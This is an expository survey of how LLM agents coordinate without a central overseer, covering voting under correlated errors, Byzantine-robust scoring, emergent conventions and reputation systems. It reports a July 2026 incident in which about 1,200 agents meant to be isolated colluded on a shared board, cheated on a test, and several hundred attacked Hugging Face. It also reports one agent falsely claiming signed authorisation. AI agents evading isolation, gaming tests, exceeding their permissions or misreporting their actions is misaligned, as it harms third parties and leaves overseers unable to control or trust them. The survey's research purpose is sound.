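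Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to LLM agents, arguing that they can share a notebook without locks as long as they only add to it. This holds for the entries, but not always for the conclusions agents draw from them. In DeLM's log, a FAIL entry can overturn an earlier FACT, so an agent that has read only the FACT may still convert its prices from the wrong currency. A language model may also draw different conclusions if it reads the same entries in a different order. According to *Complete CALM* (2026), the theorem's original proof covered only programs in Datalog, a database query language, and showed that work that isn't monotonic needs coordination somewhere, but not where.

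### What changes when the answers are text

Conventional computers can vote because, as Lamport and colleagues note, working processors with the same input produce the same output. But two honest LLM agents rarely write the same paragraph. If Ben's agent writes that costs will rise "by about a tenth" and Chloe's agent writes "10.4%", a program that compares characters counts two different answers. So some agent has to judge whether answers match, and that agent may itself be wrong or dishonest. Even a careful judge could match 10% with 10.4% and 10.4% with 10.8%, but not 10% with 10.8%. Which answer has a majority then depends on which one the judge compares the others with first.

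Shared mistakes are a bigger problem because the classical limits assume that no more than *f* agents fail at once. If ten copies of one model all misread the same table, all ten are faulty, and a protocol built to tolerate three faults will lead them to agree on the wrong number.

Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If the agents are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. The middle column below assumes that the agents are right or wrong together on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

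| Number of voters | Independent errors | Half the questions shared | Always right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% | 70% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.1% | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | 70% |

In the middle column, the whole group is wrong together on 30% of half the questions, or 15% of the total, and adding voters cannot correct those errors. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as voters are added, the error of a majority vote falls only to the share of situations in which a common cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

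In real panels, models make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

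Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the panel of nine judges, φ was 0.391, so their votes were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth less than 2.6 independent votes.

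Other subjects show the same pattern. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about shares. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

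Using models from different companies has limited benefit, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies.

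Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 10% of false claims, both accept a given false claim 1% of the time when their errors are independent, and 4.2% of the time when ρ is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, reading the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, but the rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgements, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the ten owners have to choose between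 a more accurate checker and a merely different one, they should probably take the more accurate one.

Voting also has a limit, because a vote can only pick an answer that some agent gave. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, ran 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all the models failed on 5.2% of the problems (only 17), so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Agents that work out a new answer together can exceed this limit, but they first have to notice that all the existing answers are wrong.

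### Scoring every answer instead of voting on one

In many systems that tolerate Byzantine agents, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. If the proposal fails, they try again, usually with a new leader. Several bad leaders in a row cause long delays, and a mediocre proposal can win because nobody compares it with the alternatives. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system with no leader.

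It has two groups of agents, workers and evaluators. Each worker answers the user's question independently and broadcasts its answer, using a protocol that ensures all the evaluators receive the same text. Each evaluator then gives every answer five marks from 0 to 20, one each for avoiding factual errors, made-up content, departures from the instructions, departures from the context, and faulty logic. The evaluators broadcast their marks, and each one combines them in the same way and returns the answer with the highest total.

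The peers combine the evaluators' marks with a geometric median, the point whose total distance to the marks is smallest. When each evaluator gives a single mark, this is the ordinary median. If four honest evaluators give an answer 80, 82, 85 and 88 and a dishonest one gives it 0, the average drops to 67, but the median is 82.

On 100 difficult exam questions, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for leader-based voting when a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes and 50 when it needed a simple majority. But Jo and Park estimated the leader-based results without running those systems. They assumed that the leader always proposed roughly the worst answer that could still win enough votes, so the comparison exaggerates the gain. They also used small models as workers and much stronger ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, as evaluators, and did not test how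 well an evaluator would do if it answered the questions itself.

The evaluators took about 221 seconds to agree, however many agents were Byzantine. The simulated leader-based systems took longer with each bad leader, on the assumption that the bad leaders all came first. In another test, DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer when six of the 14 evaluators were dishonest and gave full marks to a bad answer and none to the rest. The system can tolerate more than a third of evaluators being dishonest because the agents sign their messages and the design assumes a known maximum delay.

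With seven dishonest evaluators, the bad answer won, although the eight honest ones were still a majority. Honest evaluators disagree about quality, so their marks are spread out, while colluding evaluators can all give the same mark. The bad answers were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers, but the honest evaluators still made mistakes. One wrong answer from an honest worker scored 83.0, while a correct one scored 55.6.

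### Whether LLM agents reach agreement

DecentLLMs leaves the final decision to ordinary software, whereas *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can agree just by talking. It placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could message only its neighbours. The agents had to agree on either 0 or 1, and none was dishonest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time, Gemini 2.0 Flash 85% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 67%. But with 100 agents, all using Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to nearly zero on this task and four others, such as electing a leader. Agents often settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and tended to believe what their neighbours told them, even when it was false.

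In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave agents a wider choice. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50. In every round, it saw everyone's proposals, made a new one and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if the honest agents settled on a number that one of them had started with and two-thirds of all agents voted to stop within 50 rounds. With no dishonest agents, 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

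The larger of two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some peers might be malicious reduced their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. Adding one Byzantine agent to a group of eight sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents usually failed because they ran out of time, and they rarely agreed on a bad number.

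Ordinary code can prevent much of this. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents. By the 3*f* + 1 rule, a suitable protocol could tolerate up to seven liars. Without a filter, the agents agreed in seven runs out of ten with no liars, one out of ten with two liars and three out of ten with four. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the *f* lowest and *f* highest proposals before each agent reads the rest. With two or four liars, the agents then agreed every time. The filter also worked when it was set for six liars but there were fewer or none.

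However, the liars in this test pushed towards 0 or 50, which are exactly the proposals that the filter removes. A subtler liar could stay within the honest range. Both games also used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the strongest current models would probably do better. ScienceAlert's *1000 ai agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* reports that large groups of capable models can settle on the same choice without any protocol.

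The filter works on numbers because a program can sort them, but no program can pick out the lowest and highest drafts of a chapter. The ten report-writers can still make their last decision by counting signatures. Each agent signs the fingerprint of one version, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and the report goes out once seven agents have signed the same fingerprint. Two versions can't both get seven signatures, because at least four agents would have to sign both, and only the liars, of whom there are at most three, would do that. If the liars refuse to sign anything, the seven honest agents can still release the report, but only if they all choose the same draft. If they split four to three, neither version goes out and they have to try again, perhaps by taking turns to propose a single draft.

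## How shared conventions arise without a designer

The ten report-writers can vote on a final draft, but voting on everything would take too long. They also have to write dates the same way, name files so that peers can find them, and know what a peer means by marking a chapter "done". Conventions can settle these matters without a vote. A convention is a pattern of behavior that each agent follows because it expects the others to follow it. Driving on the left is one example, and driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it.

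### The naming game

Researchers use an experiment called the naming game to study how conventions form. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with populations of LLM agents, usually 24 at a time. In each round, a program picks two agents at random and shows them the same ten letters in different orders. Each agent chooses a letter without knowing the other's choice. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50. Before choosing, each agent sees the letters that it and its partners chose in its last five rounds, and the points it earned.

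The instructions tell each agent to maximise its own points. They don't mention a wider population or identify the partner, and agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees.

If every agent chooses at random, two agents match one time in ten, and each loses an average of 35 points per game (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35). If a share *x* of the other agents choose the letter K, then choosing K earns an average of 100*x* − 50(1 − *x*) = 150*x* − 50 points. The most common letter is therefore the best choice, although it earns points on average only if more than a third of the others choose it.

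No agent can see which letter is most common, but the five games each one remembers give it enough evidence. Suppose that, by luck, five of the 24 agents start with K and no other letter has more than three. Those five match their partners slightly more often than the rest. Agents tend to repeat a letter that has just matched and to copy their partner's letter after a mismatch, so K spreads, and the more it spreads, the more often it matches. In a two-letter version with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a successful first game and switched 97.3% of the time after a failed one.

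Ashery and colleagues tested four models, and populations of each settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by about round 15, and Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations choosing from 26 letters also converged, as did populations of 200 agents. These larger populations needed about as many rounds as the small ones, though each round contained more games.

The classical naming game uses simple programs instead of language models. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the rules. Each program keeps a list of words. In each game, two programs are paired, and one sends the other a word from its list. If the receiver already has that word, both delete all their other words. If not, the receiver adds it to its list. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026)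 found that the programs took a median of 2,076 games to reach a consensus, and that language models were between two and 28 times as fast when they converged at all.

Some of that speed comes from copies of one model making the same obvious choice before any of them has learned from the others. With five of the models in the same benchmark, the agents matched in all of the first twenty games, always on the first name in the list. Ashery and colleagues prevented this by shuffling the letters for each agent, but each of their populations still ran on a single model. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hayler and colleagues in which frontier agents coordinated well with copies of their own model but poorly with other models. The ten report-writers run on different models, so they will probably need more practice than these experiments suggest.

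### Preferences that only the group has

A convention can reflect a preference that each agent already had. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start. But groups can also develop preferences that their members did not have. Ashery and colleagues offered ten letters, not including A, and found that individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no clear favorite in their first game. Populations of these agents still settled on some letters much more often than on others.

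In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents started with almost no preference between Q and M but came to favor M. They picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. The shift came from agents reacting differently to histories that mirrored each other. Agents that had failed twice, by playing Q against M and then M against Q, picked M next 54.9% of the time. Agents that had failed twice with the letters reversed picked M next 84.8% of the time. If the agents treated the two letters alike, those percentages would add up to 100. After the third game, agents met M more often in successful games, which strengthened its lead.

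Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss preferences that form through interaction, so Ashery and colleagues argue that developers should also test models in groups. Their experiments used only letters, though, and groups may not form preferences about people or products in the same way.

The number of agents also matters. In the follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed individual agents' preferences and sometimes created new ones. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes how the study modelled large populations without making millions of model calls. For eleven pairs of competing words, the researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after a given history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities.

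In a small population, chance results in a few early games can decide which of two words everyone adopts. Above a certain size, these chance effects average out, and populations that start alike always settle on the same word, even in some cases where the other word would have been just as stable once everyone used it. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A trial with ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a thousand will behave.

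### How a stubborn minority changes a convention

To find out how easily a convention can change, Ashery and colleagues started with populations that had already agreed on one of two letters. They then added a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. Both agents lose points when their letters don't match, but only the uncommitted agent can respond by switching.

Theoretical models predict that between 10% and 40% of a population must be committed to a new convention to overturn the old one, and experiments with people support a figure of 25%. The share needed varied far more in the LLM populations, from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67%, a majority, with Llama 2. With Llama 3.1, populations that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without any committed agents.

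A simple calculation helps explain the range. Suppose ordinary agents copy the majority of their last five partners. With six committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent plays a committed one in 6 of every 23 games on average. The chance that at least three of its last five partners were committed is about 12%, so some agents will soon switch and start persuading others. With one committed agent among 48, the chance is about 0.01%. One agent is very unlikely to overturn a convention this way, so the Llama 3 agents must already have been likely to abandon the weaker letter. Agents were much less likely to abandon the stronger one.

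The exact thresholds probably mean little for today's agents, because all four models date from 2023 and 2024, and for three of them a minority counted as successful only if it won within 30 rounds. However, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* found a similar effect at the human threshold, with six committed agents among 24 overturning a convention in 162 games.

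Conventions are therefore easier to attack than votes. Three dishonest report-writers cannot produce the seven signatures needed to release a draft. But if those three mark every unchecked chapter "done", the other seven may start to do the same, and "done" will no longer mean that anyone has checked the figures.

### Learning from what others leave behind

Stigmergy can also let agents work together without knowing of each other, as four agents did through a shared scratch space in an experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. In one run, one agent did half of a computation and saved its result, 34, as "C_B". Another did the other half and saved 39 as "C_A". Both checked the scratch space again, found the missing half and submitted the product, 1,326. They didn't need to agree on labels because both task descriptions already used those names.

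The other two agents used the same label for different things. Each had its own number sequence to continue and saved the result as "eighth_term", so the second agent's result overwrote the first's. The first agent then read back 77, decided it was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52.

Abrahamsson and colleagues built the experiment twice, independently. Both halves of the pair succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but in none when each agent had its own scratch space. This success depended on an instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed it, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. The agents had looked only once, at the start, when the space was empty.

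Traces can also make up for a lack of memory. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a way to send messages and a shared text store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next, so they could preserve information only by writing it to the store and repeatedly rewriting it. They cooperated and worked out ways to manage the storage without being instructed to do so.

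Pal, Wang and Buehler, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried this on a much larger scale in August 2026. Their simulated world, SwarmWorld, contains hundreds of LLM agents that start out identical, build devices and write the programs that control them. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary from a technology research institute, the simulator then removes the agents and tests how well the devices cope with disturbances the agents never saw.

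The agents came to specialise as explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. According to the paper, as quoted by Downes (2026) in *SwarmWorld*, "No agent was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker." Agents usually began reusing a technology after seeing a device, and less often after hearing about it from a peer. Agents could therefore learn from a working device without ever meeting its builder.

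Agents that shared a world produced a wider and more resilient range of devices than agents searching alone. But isolated agents remained competitive at finding the single best device, so the paper claims only "a bounded form of swarm advantage". The agents also formed clusters around a few local hubs, with some agents linking one cluster to another.

### The message board of July 2026

In the largest known case of agents making their own conventions, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. They were cheating on a test, and about 700 of them attacked another company, Hugging Face.

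OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at the company. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. These AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. The researchers warn that the analysts may have made the agents they studied look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. They also cannot rule out that the analysts lied, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity, and many times of day are reconstructions. The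 message counts came from simple text searches, so they are probably more reliable than the accounts of what agents did and why.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Agents gave themselves handles, often based on their tasks, and their messages came to follow a pattern. A typical message started with "zz" and a word for its type, such as ASK, OFFER, IDEA or ANSWER. It then named the sender and often the recipient, and ended with a label to use in replies. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,400 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,300 questions and requests, and 3,800 that coordinated work.

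The first message on the board already began with "zz". The investigators used those letters to pick out messages, so they could have missed agents that wrote differently. But they examined the remaining entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Unlike in the naming game, agents earned no points for matching, but a message in the usual form was easier for others to find and answer.

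#### Mailboxes

Personal mailboxes caught on more slowly. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder for messages to itself and announced it on the board, but no agent ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded, so it created its own inbox and asked its peers to use it, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. A few minutes later, it tried to put a reply in a peer's inbox, found that the peer had none, and went back to the main list. The peer first used the second agent's inbox about five hours after that, and later made its own.

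The idea then spread by copying. About eight hours after the second agent's invention, another inbox appeared, and within seven minutes a further agent had looked inside it and decided to use the same form. That agent's inbox eventually held 124 entries. In all, 19,504 messages used mailboxes. The first inventor's idea was just as good, but a mailbox is only useful once other agents post in it.

#### Owners, holds and vetoes

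Agents also needed rules for shared files and equipment. They began to name an owner for each item, and to post HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to end an activity, or VETO to block a proposal. No software enforced these rules, so they worked only when agents chose to follow them.

One team of agents had a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change. The file disappeared and the owner stopped answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule, so it looked at how another member had handled an earlier emergency. It then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the restored file as it was. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email a real person. One peer vetoed the request, and the agent did not send the email.

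At other times the rules failed. One agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. Another announced a higher-stakes step, gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied. The peers had almost no chance to object, because they had to look at the board and then post an answer. In the arithmetic experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, a single step could take an agent over half a minute. If a rule treats silence as consent, its deadline needs to be long enough for slow peers to reply.

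#### A hierarchy that nobody imposed

The test gave no agent authority over any other, but a newcomer soon became a leading coordinator. It had the same task as the agent that had founded the board, and much more computing budget left. The founder was running out of budget and gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts", a problem Carlini's sixteen compiler agents also had, and began to assign work.

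While it was active, this agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, investigators found that nine had at some point received work that originated with it. The result was a loose hierarchy. Other agents issued about nine-tenths of the assignments, different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face, and no coordinator could force a peer to obey. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls the result "a sprawling hierarchy" and the agent "the new boss", which suggests a tighter structure than the one that formed.

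The agents may have learned to work together in training rather than developing the habit on their own. According to Wijk and colleagues, one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how much this training mattered.

Pressure may also have played a part. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) contrasts the July agents, which urgently needed help, with populations such as Moltbook's, which had no urgent shared task. It also notes that pressure alone is not enough, because agents in a test called Silo-Bench had every reason to coordinate but still failed to combine what they knew.

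*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of need more directly. The researchers gave each of five copies of a model eight hidden mathematical functions. The agents could test a limited number of inputs and had to predict the outputs for other inputs. The researchers told the agents about a message board but did not mention other agents or ask for posts. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.

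When all five agents had the same functions and eight tests per function, GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run on the message board, and Google's Argon 4 agents posted about 29. Argon 4's average score, out of 1, rose from 0.629 without the board to 0.943 with it. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gained about 0.1 each, while the other models gained little or nothing. Models that learned from their peers posted more when they shared more functions, and least when they had the most tests of their own. Posting therefore depended partly on need, but also on the model, since Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 posted nothing when they faced the same problem.

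#### Signing messages

The July board had no accounts, and any agent could post under any handle. On the morning of 13 July, an agent admitted that it had confused two handles, accidentally posted as someone else and set off an action it had not intended. Another agent worried that a peer might do this on purpose.

The agents responded with digital signatures. An agent posted a public key next to its handle, then signed its messages with the matching private key, which it kept secret. Anyone could check that a later message came from whoever had posted the key. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. One agent planned to sign only its high-stakes messages, such as permission to go ahead.

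A signature shows that two messages have the same author, but not who that author is or whether it deserves trust. It also protects only the agents that check it. One agent considered verifying a signature but acted on the message without doing so, then reported that it had acted with signed authorisation. The custom of signing messages outlasted the agents that started it. After 13 July, a later group found the board, saw the signed messages and began to sign its own.

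## How reputation makes cooperation pay

An agent gives up nothing by following a convention its peers already follow, but it does give something up when it helps a peer. Suppose Ana's agent could spend $1 of computing time checking Ben's chapter and save Ben $5 of corrections. Ben would gain more than Ana would lose, but Ana's agent works for Ana, who would be $1 worse off unless the help was repaid. If the two agents expect to work together again, Ben's agent can return the favour, which is direct reciprocity. In a large network they may never meet again, so any repayment has to come from someone else. Indirect reciprocity means helping agents because they have helped others. It depends on reputation, the information about an agent's past conduct that others use when deciding how to treat it.

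### The donation game

Researchers study this problem with the donation game. In each round, a program pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor can give up *c* points to give the recipient a larger number of points, *b*, or refuse. No pair meets twice. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, an agent that takes one turn in each role earns 5 − 1 = 4 points if everyone helps and nothing if nobody does. But a donor keeps one more point by refusing, whatever the others do.

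Now suppose that agents help every recipient except those they know to have refused others, and let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. Over one turn in each role, an agent that helps earns *b* − *c*. A cheat pays nothing, but gets help only from donors who don't know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b* on average. Helping pays better if

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

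With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, helping earns more than cheating only if donors know the recipient's record more than 20% of the time. If they know it half the time, a helper earns 4 points and a cheat earns 2.5. If they know it 10% of the time, the helper still earns 4 but the cheat earns 4.5. This calculation assumes that cheats are rare, that records are accurate and that a cheat can't come back under a new name.

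Agents also need to expect future rounds in which a good reputation will benefit them. If they know which round is the last, a donor in that round gains nothing by helping, so it refuses. A good reputation then has no value in the round before, so donors refuse there too, and so on back to the first round. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, prove this for self-interested agents. They also prove that cooperation can last in an endless game with public records if γ is at least *c*/*b*, where γ is the weight an agent gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. But even then cooperation may never begin, because universal refusal is also stable: an agent that starts helping alone only loses points.

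### Why image scoring fails

In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, a simple way to keep records. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and agents help anyone whose score is high enough.

Image scoring is flawed because it ignores whom the donor refused. Suppose Dana's agent never helps anyone, so Ben's agent refuses to help it. Chloe's agent learns only that Ben's agent refused somebody, so it lowers the score of Ben's agent. If half of all donors know about the refusal and would refuse Ben's agent in return, refusing saves Ben's agent 1 point but loses it an expected 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. So whenever *q* is high enough to make helping worthwhile, punishing a cheat loses more points than it saves, on average.

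Ben's agent does better if it helps everyone, including cheats. Agents that do this are called second-order free riders, because they leave the work of refusing cheats to others. Once such agents take over, cheats can spread again, according to Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports that in later models, image scoring could not keep cooperation stable if agents sometimes failed to give help they had meant to give.

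### Standing and the leading eight

Standing rules fix this by taking the recipient's reputation into account. Under simple standing, a donor loses its good name only by refusing a good recipient, so Ben's agent can refuse Dana's and keep its good name. The table shows how four rules label a donor after each choice. The last column gives the cooperation rate calculated in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) for a population of 100 that agrees on everyone's reputation, with *b* five times *c* and occasional errors.

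| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Under stern judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping partners with good reputations and refusing to help those with bad ones. Any other choice earns it a bad reputation. Under shunning, a donor paired with a bad agent gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps, so bad reputations spread.

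Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for stable rules, letting the donor's own reputation count as well. That makes eight cases to judge (two actions, two kinds of donor and two kinds of recipient), so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign reputations. With 2⁴ = 16 ways to decide when to help, there are 4,096 combinations. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation stable despite errors. They include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring. Under all eight, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a good agent and a bad reputation by refusing to, and a good agent can refuse to help a bad one without losing its good reputation. They differ in how they treat other dealings with bad agents, such as a good agent helping a bad one.

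*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) later identified exactly which norms stay stable when agents make errors. Like the original search, it covers only public reputations.

### What happens when observers disagree

When reputations are public, everyone holds the same opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority assigning each reputation and the whole population adopting it. A network without an overseer has no such authority. Each agent sees only some of what happens and may misread it.

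Suppose Ben's agent and Chloe's agent both use stern judging and start with a good opinion of everyone. Dana's agent helps a peer, but Chloe's agent misreads this as a refusal and marks Dana's agent as bad. Emil's agent then helps Dana's. Both observers see this correctly, but Ben's agent approves because Emil's agent helped a good peer, while Chloe's agent disapproves because it helped a bad one. When Farah's agent refuses to help Emil's, the observers disagree about Farah's agent as well. One misreading has led to three disagreements. Under image scoring, the observers would have disagreed only about Dana's agent, because that rule ignores the recipient's reputation.

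In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured how much harm this does by simulating populations of 50 with *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. Bystanders saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of those. Each of the leading eight competed with always helping and always refusing, and agents tended to copy whichever strategy earned more.

Four of the eight rules, including simple standing and stern judging, accounted for less than 1% of the population over time, and nearly all agents always refused to help. Those four rules count it as good when one bad agent refuses to help another, so cheats can earn good reputations by refusing each other. The best rule was consistent standing, which resembles stern judging but requires two bad agents to help each other. It made up 89% of the population, but the cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

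In these simulations *q* was 0.9, far above the 0.2 that the formula requires. Knowing a partner's record is therefore not enough if agents read the record differently. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) proposes one remedy, which is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores so that a single misreading changes an opinion only slightly.

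### How language models judge a refusal

LLM agents judge others by their own rules. Pires and colleagues gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or a bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping someone with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing to help them.

The models' judgements differed on how to treat people with bad reputations. Most models rated helping them as good, but their ratings of refusing to help varied. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, newer models in most families were closer to simple standing, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging. The judgements also varied with the situation and, to a lesser extent, with the gender and cultural background suggested by people's names.

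Pires and colleagues then simulated human populations that adopted each model's judgements. Llama 3.3 70B's judgements produced the most cooperation when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements produced a moderate amount in both cases. So the rule that works best when agents share a reliable record may work worst when each agent keeps its own.

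The ten report-writers run on different models, so they could disagree about a peer even if they all saw the same event correctly. Instructions can bring their judgements closer together. When Pires and colleagues told four models that their judgements would influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring.

### Generations of agents

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether LLM agents would develop indirect reciprocity on their own. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played 12 rounds. A donor could give away any amount, and the recipient received twice as much. The donor saw what share of its units the recipient had given to its partner in the previous round, what share that partner had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies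 before writing their own. Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of the five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did not reliably become more cooperative, and GPT-4o agents gave less over time. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 20%, while one from the tenth opened with 6%.

A generous start seems to have helped. The three successful Sonnet runs began with average gifts of 50%, 53% and 54%, and the two failed runs with 44% and 47%. Sonnet made less progress when donors saw only the recipient's last gift and nothing about the recipient's partner. This would be expected under standing rules, because a donor needs to know who the partner was to tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

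However, reputation may not have caused all of the increase. New Sonnet agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may simply tend to write kinder strategies with each revision. Vallinder and Hughes did not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes the same gap and uses a comparison group in its own experiment to separate this drift from the effects of selection.

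### Scores, gossip and cut ties

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that builds reputation into the agents. Each agent writes a short description of every peer it deals with and gives the peer a score from −1 to 1. It keeps a similar record of how it thinks others see it. After an encounter, it may gossip, passing on a report about a third agent's conduct. It also decides whether to keep its link to a peer, so agents that cheat can lose their partners.

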